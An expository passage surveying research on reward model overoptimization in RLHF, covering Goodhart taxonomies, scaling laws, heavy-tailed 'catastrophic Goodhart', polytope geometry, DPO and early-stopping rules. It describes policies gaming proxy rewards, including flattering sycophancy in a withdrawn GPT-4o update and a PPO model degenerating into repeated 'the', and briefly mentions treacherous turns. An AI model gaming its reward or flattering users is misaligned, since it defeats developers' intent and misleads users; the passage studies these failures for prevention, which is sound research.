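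Since V did fall in the experiment, the error must have broken one of these assumptions, or another Goodhart effect must have been present.

### Do α and β measure separate Goodhart effects?

Gao and colleagues suggest which Goodhart effects account for which parts of the curves. U rises roughly linearly, with slope s. Independent normal noise would make V rise with slope bs, so they take the gap between s and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, and its decrease in larger reward models to greater robustness. They leave out adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to produce any.

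This is an interpretation of fitted curves. The experiment did not measure any of the effects separately, and in the reinforcement-learning formula the division between α and β isn't unique. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats leaves the curve unchanged but moves part of the β term into α.

The constant α is also hard to explain by selection on noisy scores alone. Under such selection, the gain in V at a given distance would be proportional to the correlation between U and V. Small reward models predict V less well, so they should have a lower α. But in reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies whose sizes differed by a factor of a thousand.

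V can also fall because of noise alone, without any move into unfamiliar territory, if the amount of noise depends on V. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy U is therefore right on average at every value of V. But only mediocre responses can reach a very high score by luck, and they outnumber the good ones there. Average V is 0.74 among responses with U above 1, 0.57 for U above 2 and 0.34 for U above 3. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as 0, but the average in fact slowly climbs back towards 1, and never gets far above 1 however hard one selects. One could call this effect regressional because the error is pure noise, or extremal because the usual relation between U and V fails at high scores.

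Kwa and colleagues favor explaining the 2022 results by a dependence between X and V. The open reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed error independent of V would not have produced a decline. They suggest that answers with high error may have features that lower V, such as excessive length. They also consider the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed error, which could explain the decline without such a dependence.

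Wen and colleagues' 90 proxy-gold pairs allow a more direct check on the regressional account. If the noise is independent and normal, the slope is b = sin²(π(a − ½)), where a is the share of response pairs that a proxy ranks correctly. An accuracy of 75% implies a slope of one half. Under best-of-n, some of the proxy-gold pairs did not fit the predicted relationship. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, V hardly fell as KL increased. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as gold, V declined noticeably for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart dominated in the first case and that more complex effects contributed in the second. The same base model and optimization method can therefore give either curve, depending on which network defines V. This supports the claim that something beyond ordinary noise causes the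 decline, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Attributing β to extremal Goodhart is also puzzling because Demski and Garrabrant describe the extremal effect as a sharp change, often with little or no warning, whereas the best-of-n curve was smooth enough to predict in advance. Averaging across questions may explain the difference. On the riddle, V dropped by 0.64 between n = 10 and n = 30. If such drops happen at a different n for each question, average V declines gradually. A developer could then forecast when average V will peak without knowing which answers are about to go wrong.

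The exclusion of adversarial effects depends partly on the narrow definition that Gao and colleagues use, since Manheim and Garrabrant's definition would include the PPO runs. The experiment also did not test for active manipulation. The best evidence that V can fall without manipulation comes from best-of-n, where V fell even though the policy never changed and so cannot have learned anything about the reward model.

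### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

PPO used much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same change in V. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, puts the difference at about ten times. KL grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in PPO, where each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Some of PPO's KL may come from changes in wording that affect neither U nor V. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it works well within each one.

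The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted V against U instead. PPO initially needed a larger rise in U to match best-of-n's gain in V, but it later reached a higher peak in V.

Some alignment researchers have argued in online discussions that this similarity need not hold in general, because reinforcement learning and sampling can find different high-scoring responses. If U and V are positively correlated across a policy's responses, the response with the highest U out of 1,000 samples will normally have a high V too. Training could instead shift the whole distribution towards a higher U without changing V. For example, a network might have partly separate mechanisms for being right and for sounding right, and training could strengthen only the second.

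This possibility limits what the regressional formula proves, because the formula describes the average V at each value of U under the starting policy. Best-of-n preserves that relationship, but training can change it, so under reinforcement learning even a reward model with perfectly well-behaved noise doesn't guarantee that V will rise. But training might well strengthen both mechanisms, one only slightly more than the other, which would make the result hard to distinguish from selection. The 2022 curves fit that milder view better, but they can't settle the question for longer training, because best-of-n would need about 30 trillion samples to reach a distance of 30 nats from the starting policy, which reinforcement learning can easily exceed.

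Best-of-n and PPO seem to depend on different parts of a reward model. Wen and colleagues tested which comparisons best predict the quality of the optimized policy. The most informative were between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between very good and middling answers for PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so errors among the best answers affect it more.

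Adding an explicit KL penalty to PPO raised U at a given distance from the initial policy but did not measurably raise V. The penalty affected V only by stopping the policy sooner, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

The 2022 experiment gave no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and derives it from two limits.

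The first limit comes from KL. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation σ under the starting policy. For any positive number t, a policy within K nats of the start can raise average V by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The maximum gain is therefore proportional to √KL, which explains why V rises roughly in a straight line with d at first. The same argument applied to −V limits losses to the same size. So if V is normal, the best-of-n formula must eventually fail, because the losses it predicts grow with d² while the limit grows only with d.

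The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses would be suitable answers to a given prompt, an optimizer can at best pick the winner from about 2pM informative candidates. The highest of m independent normal values exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m). Together the limits give

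gain in V ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of this. Returns to data diminish steeply, since doubling the second limit requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. The peak value of V followed √log M closely, and much better than it followed M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990) and statistical tests could not distinguish them, though with clean labels the tests favored √log M for the larger proxies.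 The pattern also held when the researchers sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels.

These results cover best-of-n and a calculated version of the KL-penalized optimum, but not trained policies. The theory explains the height of the peak better than the decline after it. Its ideal proxy is the expected value of V given the comparisons, and optimizing it never does harm on average. With that proxy, V would level off if there were too little data, but it wouldn't fall. For V to fall, the reward model has to generalize incorrectly from its data, for example by giving high scores to answers unlike any in that data.

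### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), increases the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, using the starting policy as the baseline. The quantity τ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] acts as an implicit reward, obtained by rearranging the earlier formula for the KL-penalized optimum to isolate U. Training does not involve generating or scoring new answers.

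Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization here too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As a stand-in for V, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. This rate generally rose and then fell as KL increased, and in runs with a loose KL limit it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest barely did so under IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

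The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference between log d and d.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a different cause for the decline. In ordinary RLHF, the policy produces unfamiliar answers and the reward model overrates some of them. In direct methods, the training objective leaves the probability of unfamiliar answers largely undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and one annotator prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. If the starting policy gives these two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever they remain equally probable. This is true of a policy that gives each of them 50%, but also of one that puts nearly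 all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods did shift substantial probability to answers outside the data. Both failures involve unfamiliar answers, so either can reasonably be called "extremal", but they need different fixes, and a developer could not tell them apart from a plot of V against KL.

### What a simulated human leaves out

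These experiments use the gold model's labels to define V, so they cannot reveal cases where people's labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They add that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make a proxy better at predicting a gold model's labels than it would be at predicting people's.

Anthropic used a design closer to human data. As Lambert describes it, the company split its human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data. Errors found in both halves, such as a human preference for flattery, would raise both scores together.

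In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it because the model flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they told it. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. The new model did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison tests, although expert testers had said that something felt off. A larger reward model trained on the same ratings might have predicted users' approval more accurately, but approval was the wrong target.

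## Optimization at the boundary of what a policy can do

The 2022 experiment showed V falling but did not establish why. One possible cause is that every policy has limits, such as having to choose one action over another or use a fixed number of words. Until it reaches those limits, changes that raise U may also raise V. After that, it can raise U only by giving something up, and V may depend on what it gives up. V could fall this way without random error or an adversary.

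### Correlated rewards inside a circle

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a minimal example in which U and V are correlated normal variables, restricted to points where U² + V² ≤ n². If we draw k points and keep the one with the highest U, the chosen point at first improves on both measures as k grows. But the feasible point with the highest U is U = n, V = 0, so with enough draws V falls back toward zero.

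Suppose that both variables have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8 and n is 5. The circle excludes only about one point in 5,000, so an ordinary sample would not reveal it. Among feasible points with a given U, average V at first follows the line 0.8U. It peaks at about 2.7 when U is near 3.7, then drops to 2.0 at U = 4.5, 0.9 at U = 4.9 and zero at U = 5. Random sampling produces a point with U above 4.5 only about once in 100 million draws, but an optimizer that can move directly towards higher U could get there much sooner.

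### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) describes a similar mechanism in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has states, actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If there are finitely many states and actions, a policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, η, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less.

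A policy's expected reward is the sum of η(s, a) · U(s, a) over all states and actions. Each reward is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and policies further in that direction score higher. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or cube, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. To compare U with V, Karwowski and colleagues discard the parts of each reward that cannot affect how policies rank, then measure the angle between what remains. An angle of zero means U and V rank all policies identically.

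For a two-dimensional example, suppose a policy answers technical questions and simple questions, which are equally common. Let x be the share of technical questions that it answers at length, and y the share of simple ones. The possible policies fill a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Long answers help with technical questions and hurt with simple ones, but the reward model favors them for both:

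U = 2x + y and V = 2x − y.

The two directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53° apart. The policy starts in the middle of the square and moves by steepest ascent, always in the direction that raises U fastest.

| Stage | x | y | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

While the policy is inside the square, it moves in the direction (2, 1). V rises because the angle between U and V is below 90°, which means the gain on technical questions outweighs the loss on simple ones. At the edge, every technical question already gets a long answer, so the policy can raise U only by lengthening more answers to simple questions. It turns and moves straight up the edge, and V falls.

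The reward model overrated long answers to simple questions by the same amount throughout optimization, even before the policy reached the limit of what it could do. Until then, a larger gain had hidden the damage by outweighing it.

V does not always fall at an edge. If V were x + 3y, which is 45° from U, it would rise throughout, from 2 to 4. If V were 2x − 3y, which is 83° from U, it would rise from −0.5 to −0.25 and then drop to −1, leaving the policy worse than it started. Karwowski and colleagues show that V can start to fall at a face only if U makes a larger angle with V than with the line perpendicular to that face. The angle between U and the perpendicular is 27° here. In larger problems the policy meets many faces and changes direction at each. U rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, which makes a fall in V more likely as optimization continues.

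### How often V fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested four kinds of small decision problem: grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal, grids with a cliff that it may slip off, branching trees, and randomly generated problems with 2 to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random rewards, used one as V, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from V. They calculated policies at different strengths of optimization, using two methods that start from random behavior and end at the best policy for the proxy U.

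V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which supplied 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, and it counts falls of any size. Small falls were much more common than large ones. The figure therefore shows that the effect occurs readily in ordinary problems, but it gives little indication of how often the effect would occur with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

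The other results mostly fit the geometric account. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from V and smaller when the agent gave less weight to the future. Peaks came later when the proxy was closer to V. The amount of randomness in the environment and the number of states made no apparent difference.

### A rule for stopping early

Developers do not know V, but they may be able to bound its angle from U. Call the bound θ. If the policy's next step is at an angle φ to U, the step could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to V, and V could fall if that exceeds 90°. The rate at which U rises is ‖U‖ cos φ, where ‖U‖ is the length of U after the adjustment described above. A fall in V is therefore possible exactly when

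(gain in U) / (distance moved) < ‖U‖ sin θ.

The rule is to stop at the first step for which this holds. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality reversed.) In the two-question example, ‖U‖ is √5 (about 2.24), and an angle of 53° gives a threshold of 1.79. U rises by 2.24 per unit of distance inside the square but by only 1 along the edge, so the rule stops the policy at the edge, where V peaks.

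If θ is a correct bound, V never falls before the rule stops optimization. If U's rate of increase also declines along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on that path with the highest worst-case V, where the worst case is taken over every V of a given size within θ of U. On an irregular path, the rule may stop at a worse point, but V still does not fall. If θ is too small, V may fall before the rule stops optimization.

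Because the rule is so cautious, it would also stop at the edge if V were x + 3y, giving up three-eighths of the available improvement. In the experiments it prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the randomly generated problems to 44% on the cliff grids. The median loss in the random problems was only about 0.1%, and in some runs the rule increased the final V by preventing a fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

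In the online discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one commenter suspected that the rule would stop too early to be useful. An agent playing Mario with a reward for moving right initially becomes more likely to fall into a pit. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise too, and the agent would have to stop before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle can exclude such a perverse V. That seems right, but choosing the bound then requires real knowledge about V.

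A small angle does not guarantee a small loss either. For example, let V = y and U = y + 0.05x on a thin triangle of policies with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.01) and (1, 0). The directions of V and U are less than 3° apart, yet the policy with the highest U is (1, 0), where V is zero, its lowest value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a similar decision problem. Its proxy gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy that maximizes the proxy stays in that state, because going on to the real goal would commit it to a long wait elsewhere.

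### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy that omits some of what the designers care about. In their main example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. V is the sum of all four. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, so U is the sum of those two. To represent limited attention and space, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the feasible states again lie in a ball, now in four dimensions.

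Suppose the system starts with 2 units of each measured attribute and 6 of each unmeasured one.

| Stage | Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Reaches the limit | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for V | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best state for U | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

V continues to rise for a while after the system reaches the limit, because diversity and well-being are plentiful and losing a little of each lowers V less than the gains in the other two attributes raise it. Later, the losses outweigh the gains and V falls.

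The general model has any number of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. V increases with every attribute, but U increases with only some of them. Raising any attribute uses more of a limited resource. If optimizing U settles at some state, every attribute that U omits must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise one that U rewards.

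That need not be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two conditions that together make it one. The first is that, for any level of V, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or pushes V below that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, V ends up below any given level, whatever the optimization method and whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first condition holds, for example, if V and the resource cost are both sums of separate terms, the cost of another unit of an attribute never becomes negligible, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. In the table above, the omitted attributes stop at zero, so the damage is limited.

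Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because V may end up higher than it started if the omitted attributes cannot fall far. Let V = x + y and U = x, with x and y at least zero and 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20. Maximizing U gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V ends at about 4.25. This is lower than its value of 6 at a starting point of (3, 3), but higher than its value of 4 at (2, 2). Compactness is too strong because it rules out any V with a lower limit, although optimization can still do harm when V has one.

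Neth proposes a simpler condition, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Under this condition, optimizing U to its limit leaves V lower than it began. This seems a better practical test because it concerns the actual starting point and requires only a ranking of outcomes. It still describes only the eventual result, so V might rise first or fall immediately.

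Both versions require a proxy that ignores an attribute completely. Gao and colleagues compare their reward models' failures to this setting, but a reward model takes the whole response as input and probably gives at least some weight to most things people care about. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The polytope account covers more cases because its U can give an attribute too little or too much weight without ignoring it.

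### Does the geometry apply to language models?

For a given prompt and maximum length, there are finitely many possible responses, and a policy is a list of their probabilities. The set of all such lists is a polytope. Average U is the sum of each response's probability times its score, so it is linear in the probabilities even when the reward model is nonlinear. Probability is the limited resource, since making one response more likely makes others less likely.

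The path that training takes is a bigger problem, because training adjusts parameters that affect many responses at once and so need not follow the steepest route through the polytope. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the policy gradient for a prompt becomes very small when the policy's current responses all get similar rewards, so training will move slowly towards a much better response even if one exists. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that the route affects V. In theory, repeatedly making the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty leads to the same optimum as using a weaker penalty. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar U, but the resets gave significantly higher V.

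The meaning of the angle is also unclear. Discussing Karwowski and colleagues' work, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". If U is within ε of V everywhere, the policy that maximizes U comes within 2ε of the best possible V. The serious failures happen when U is accurate for familiar behavior and badly wrong elsewhere. One of the paper's authors largely accepted this. Their angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including many that no realistic policy would visit, so two rewards can look close on current behavior and still be far apart by this measure. For a language model, most possible strings of text are gibberish, and nobody has a good way to estimate the angle over all of them. Accuracy on a validation set is no substitute for that estimate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that reason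 before scoring and beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but this advantage often reversed when researchers optimized policies against them.

A covariance is a more practical counterpart to the angle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how much any property of the responses changes between the starting policy π₀ and the KL-penalized optimum π*. Taking V as the property gives

E[V under π*] − E[V under π₀] = Cov(V, e^(U/τ)) / Z,

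where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses, and τ and Z are as in the earlier formula for the optimum. With a strong penalty, e^(U/τ) is close to 1 + U/τ, so V rises if it is positively correlated with U. This corresponds to an angle below 90°. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring responses dominate the covariance, even if they are rare.

Differentiating the optimum gives a local version, in which the derivative of average V with respect to 1/τ equals the covariance of U and V among the *current* policy's responses. As the penalty weakens in the earlier four-response example, this covariance falls from 0.84 at τ = 1 to zero near τ = 0.67, where average V peaks, and then to −2.6 at τ = 0.5. We therefore can't use a positive correlation at the start to predict when average V will begin to fall.

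### Warning signs before V falls

Demski and Garrabrant expect extremal failures to be harder to anticipate than regressional ones. The geometry partly supports this. In the two-question example, V rises at a constant rate until the policy reaches the edge, then immediately starts to fall, so the decline can't be predicted from earlier values of V. In the recommender example, the boundary is curved, and V levels off before it declines. Averaging over many prompts, as in the 2022 experiment, would smooth the curve further.

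In the polytope, U rises more slowly after each face, which serves as a warning that V may fall. But U slows in the same way when V keeps rising, as it does with V = x + 3y. The slowdown may also be faint in language models. In the 2022 experiment, U continued to grow roughly in proportion to √KL while V fell. This result does not refute the theory, because the stopping rule uses a different measure of distance, but it gives developers little reason to rely on a slowdown in U.

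Measuring the parts of V separately should work better. In the two-question example, answers to simple questions get worse from the first step, long before average V falls. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being start to decline when the system reaches its limit, while total V is still rising. But designers often use a proxy because they cannot measure everything that matters, as Neth points out about related remedies.

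Developers who can measure V on a sample of responses can also check whether V still rises with U there. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar check during training. The check compares the rate at which a trusted evaluator detects reward hacking in all responses with the rate in responses whose U has increased. A higher rate in the second group suggests that training is creating new failures rather than leaving old ones uncorrected. The paper reports this pattern in some of its settings.

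A policy's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its network's layers, might offer a signal that is easier to obtain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared overoptimized responses with normal ones and found clear differences in these states. In one case, the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. But the researchers already knew which responses were overoptimized, so the comparison does not show that hidden states would reveal a new kind of failure before V falls.

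## Rare, very large reward errors and the KL penalty

Besides misjudging ordinary trade-offs, a reward model may make extremely rare but enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty protects against these only if errors become rarer fast enough as they get larger. Otherwise, some policies have arbitrarily high average U and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, with V no better than at the start.

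They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same research, the name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill completely but does not become much worse than random. Similarly, optimization achieves none of the gain in V that it could have, but V need not fall below its starting value.

### The KL cost of a rare event

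Suppose a policy gives a response with an error above 10,000 once in every thousand responses. This adds about 10 units or more to average U. If the starting policy gives such responses with probability q, and the new policy makes them all more likely by the same factor, the KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], with p = 0.001.

If P(X > t) = 1/t², then q is one in 100 million and the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. If P(X > t) = e^(−t), then q is e^(−10,000) and the KL divergence is about 10 nats. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds t, with the probability raised to 10/t in each case.

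| Threshold t | New probability of X > t | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t² | KL if P(X > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Gaining c units this way requires a KL divergence of roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)) nats when t is large. With the exponential tail, the logarithm equals t, so the divergence stays near one nat per unit of U. A more efficient method, which makes larger errors progressively more likely instead of using a threshold, still requires 7.6 nats for 10 units. With the 1/t² tail, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the policy uses rarer and larger errors.

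A distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive a. So log(1/P(X > t)) eventually falls below any positive multiple of t, which is why the KL penalty vanishes.

### What the theorems assume

Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems, and only the last three require X and V to be independent.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Independence? |
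|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quantity is heavy-tailed at the start | Its average can exceed any level at a KL below any ε > 0 | No |
| 2 | V is light-tailed at the start | As KL goes to 0, average V returns to its starting value | No |
| 3 | U is heavy-tailed under a language model | Some policy has average U above any level and KL below any ε > 0 | No |
| 4 | X and V are light-tailed, and V has no upper limit | As the penalty τ goes to 0, average V under the optimal policy goes to infinity | Yes |
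| 5 | X has a much heavier tail than V | As t goes to infinity, E[V given U ≥ t] returns to E[V] | Yes |
| 6 | X has a tail thinner than any exponential, and V has no upper limit | As t goes to infinity, E[V given U > t] goes to infinity | Yes |

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. A model writes by appending one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. The proof does not cover an agent whose environment responds at random.

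Catastrophic Goodhart follows from Theorems 2 and 3 together. A small KL divergence keeps the average of a light-tailed V close to its starting value but doesn't limit the average of a heavy-tailed U. For example, if V is normal, the bound σ√(2K) from the discussion of scaling laws means that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can change average V by at most 0.14 standard deviations. A policy with the same KL divergence can raise average U by any amount.

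When U is heavy-tailed, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty is, because the constant Z in the earlier formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every τ.

This does not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that U and KL would both keep growing, in which case V might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that adjusts τ to hold KL near a fixed target. The target limits how far V can rise, while U can still rise through more severe errors, so they expect training to use little of the allowed KL to improve quality. They base this argument on an informal model, not a proof.

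### When independent noise stops being benign

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the penalty works. One is that X and V are independent, which the paper's statement of the theorem omits but the section heading and the discussion of limitations include. Since U = V + X, the factor e^(U/τ) in the formula for the optimum equals e^(V/τ) · e^(X/τ). If X and V are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so average V is the same as if developers had optimized V directly at the same τ. The noise does no harm beyond adding to the KL divergence. If V and X are also normal with variance 1, for instance, average V rises by 1/τ and average U by 2/τ, with a KL divergence of 1/τ² nats.

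Strictly, this requires tails that thin out faster than any exponential, as normal tails do. With the exponential tail in the table, each unit of U adds about one nat to the KL divergence. When τ is below 1, huge errors therefore raise the reward by more than they raise the penalty, and again there is no optimum.

Theorems 5 and 6 cover selecting responses whose U exceeds a threshold, instead of using a KL penalty, and they bear directly on the idea that noise is harmless. Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error X be independent of it, with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. For U to exceed 100, a response with V = 0 needs an error above 100, and one with V = 2 needs an error above 98. The better response is only 4% more likely to pass the threshold, so the selected responses are hardly better than average. Quality makes more difference at lower thresholds. Average V is about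 0.84 for U above 3, 0.21 for U above 10 and 0.02 for U above 100. If X were normal with variance 1, average V would be about 50 for U above 100.

So V can rise and then fall even when the error is pure noise, with no boundary, no unfamiliar region and no adversary. By the taxonomy's definition, this is still regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant describes this effect as benign, which is true for normally distributed noise but not for all noise.

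An exponential error falls between the two cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang let V range evenly from 0 to 1 and add an independent exponential error. V rises and then levels off, at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. They call this a weak Goodhart effect. With a power-law error, V rises and then falls back to its unoptimized average, and V is negatively correlated with U among the top-scoring candidates. They call this a strong Goodhart effect. The correlation is negative because a candidate with a lower V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more.

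If V has a power-law tail, the result depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. In one example, the correlation between U and V is 0.99999 across all candidates, but the error has the heavier tail. Selection helps until it keeps only about the best one in four million candidates, at which point the strong effect appears. An ordinary validation set would be too small to reveal this.

Kwa and colleagues ran a similar test by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most errors a standard deviation of 1, so V accounted for most of the ordinary variation in U. With normal errors, V rose over the whole range of n. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed errors, V peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked near the top of the range. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, V never rose noticeably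 above its starting value.

An n of 100 to 1,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4 to 6 nats, well within the range of the 2022 experiment. Heavy-tailed noise alone could therefore make V rise and then fall at that distance.

Best-of-n is still less vulnerable than KL-penalized training in that, for some heavy-tailed rewards, it cannot make the average reward enormous at a tiny KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose extreme values are no more common than e^(−x^θ) allows, which can include heavy tails when θ is below 1. Under best-of-n, the average of such a reward grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), and the paper concludes that best-of-n therefore avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This bound on U does not guarantee any gain in V. By Theorem 5, if V is normally distributed and the error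 is independent with a tail of e^(−√x), the average V would still eventually return to its starting value.

### Noticing and preventing it

Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure in a trained model. They used PPO on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and took V to be the score from a reward model of the same size. To obtain U, they added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5 and did not clip the rewards. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but contained more "the"s than usual. Later, U exceeded a billion and the responses consisted largely of the word "the". The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit a heavy-tailed error, but because they designed the error themselves, it doesn't show that real reward models have one.

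Anyone reading those responses would have noticed the problem. The policies in the theorems would be harder to catch because they behave like the starting policy nearly all the time. However, a commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the theorems, pointed out that the extreme rewards must occur during training to be reinforced. A reward large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be easy to spot as an outlier. The post originally said that such a policy could be impossible to tell from the starting policy by its actions, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult" in response. He was mainly worried about future training methods that optimize better and may be too opaque for people to inspect the rewards.

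In the example with a 1/t² tail, the starting policy would produce an error above 10,000 about once in 100 million draws. Training may therefore never sample such an error unless the policy generalizes from smaller errors of the same kind, as the model in the PPO test may have done with "the".

The post also distinguishes this failure from a treacherous turn, in which a system with its own goal behaves well until it can safely misbehave. Both involve rare, extreme behavior, but a policy with catastrophic Goodhart needs no hidden goal or awareness of its situation. It misbehaves at whatever rate best balances U against the KL penalty, rather than when it judges that misbehavior will succeed.

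One remedy is to cap the factor by which any response's probability can grow, which resembles quantilization. In the example, the policy raised the probability of large errors from one in 100 million to one in a thousand, a factor of 100,000. A cap of 100 would cut the gain in U from about 20 units to 0.02, removing most of the incentive to seek out these errors. Another remedy is to clip rewards to a fixed range, as researchers often do when training agents on Atari games. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce its own errors when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

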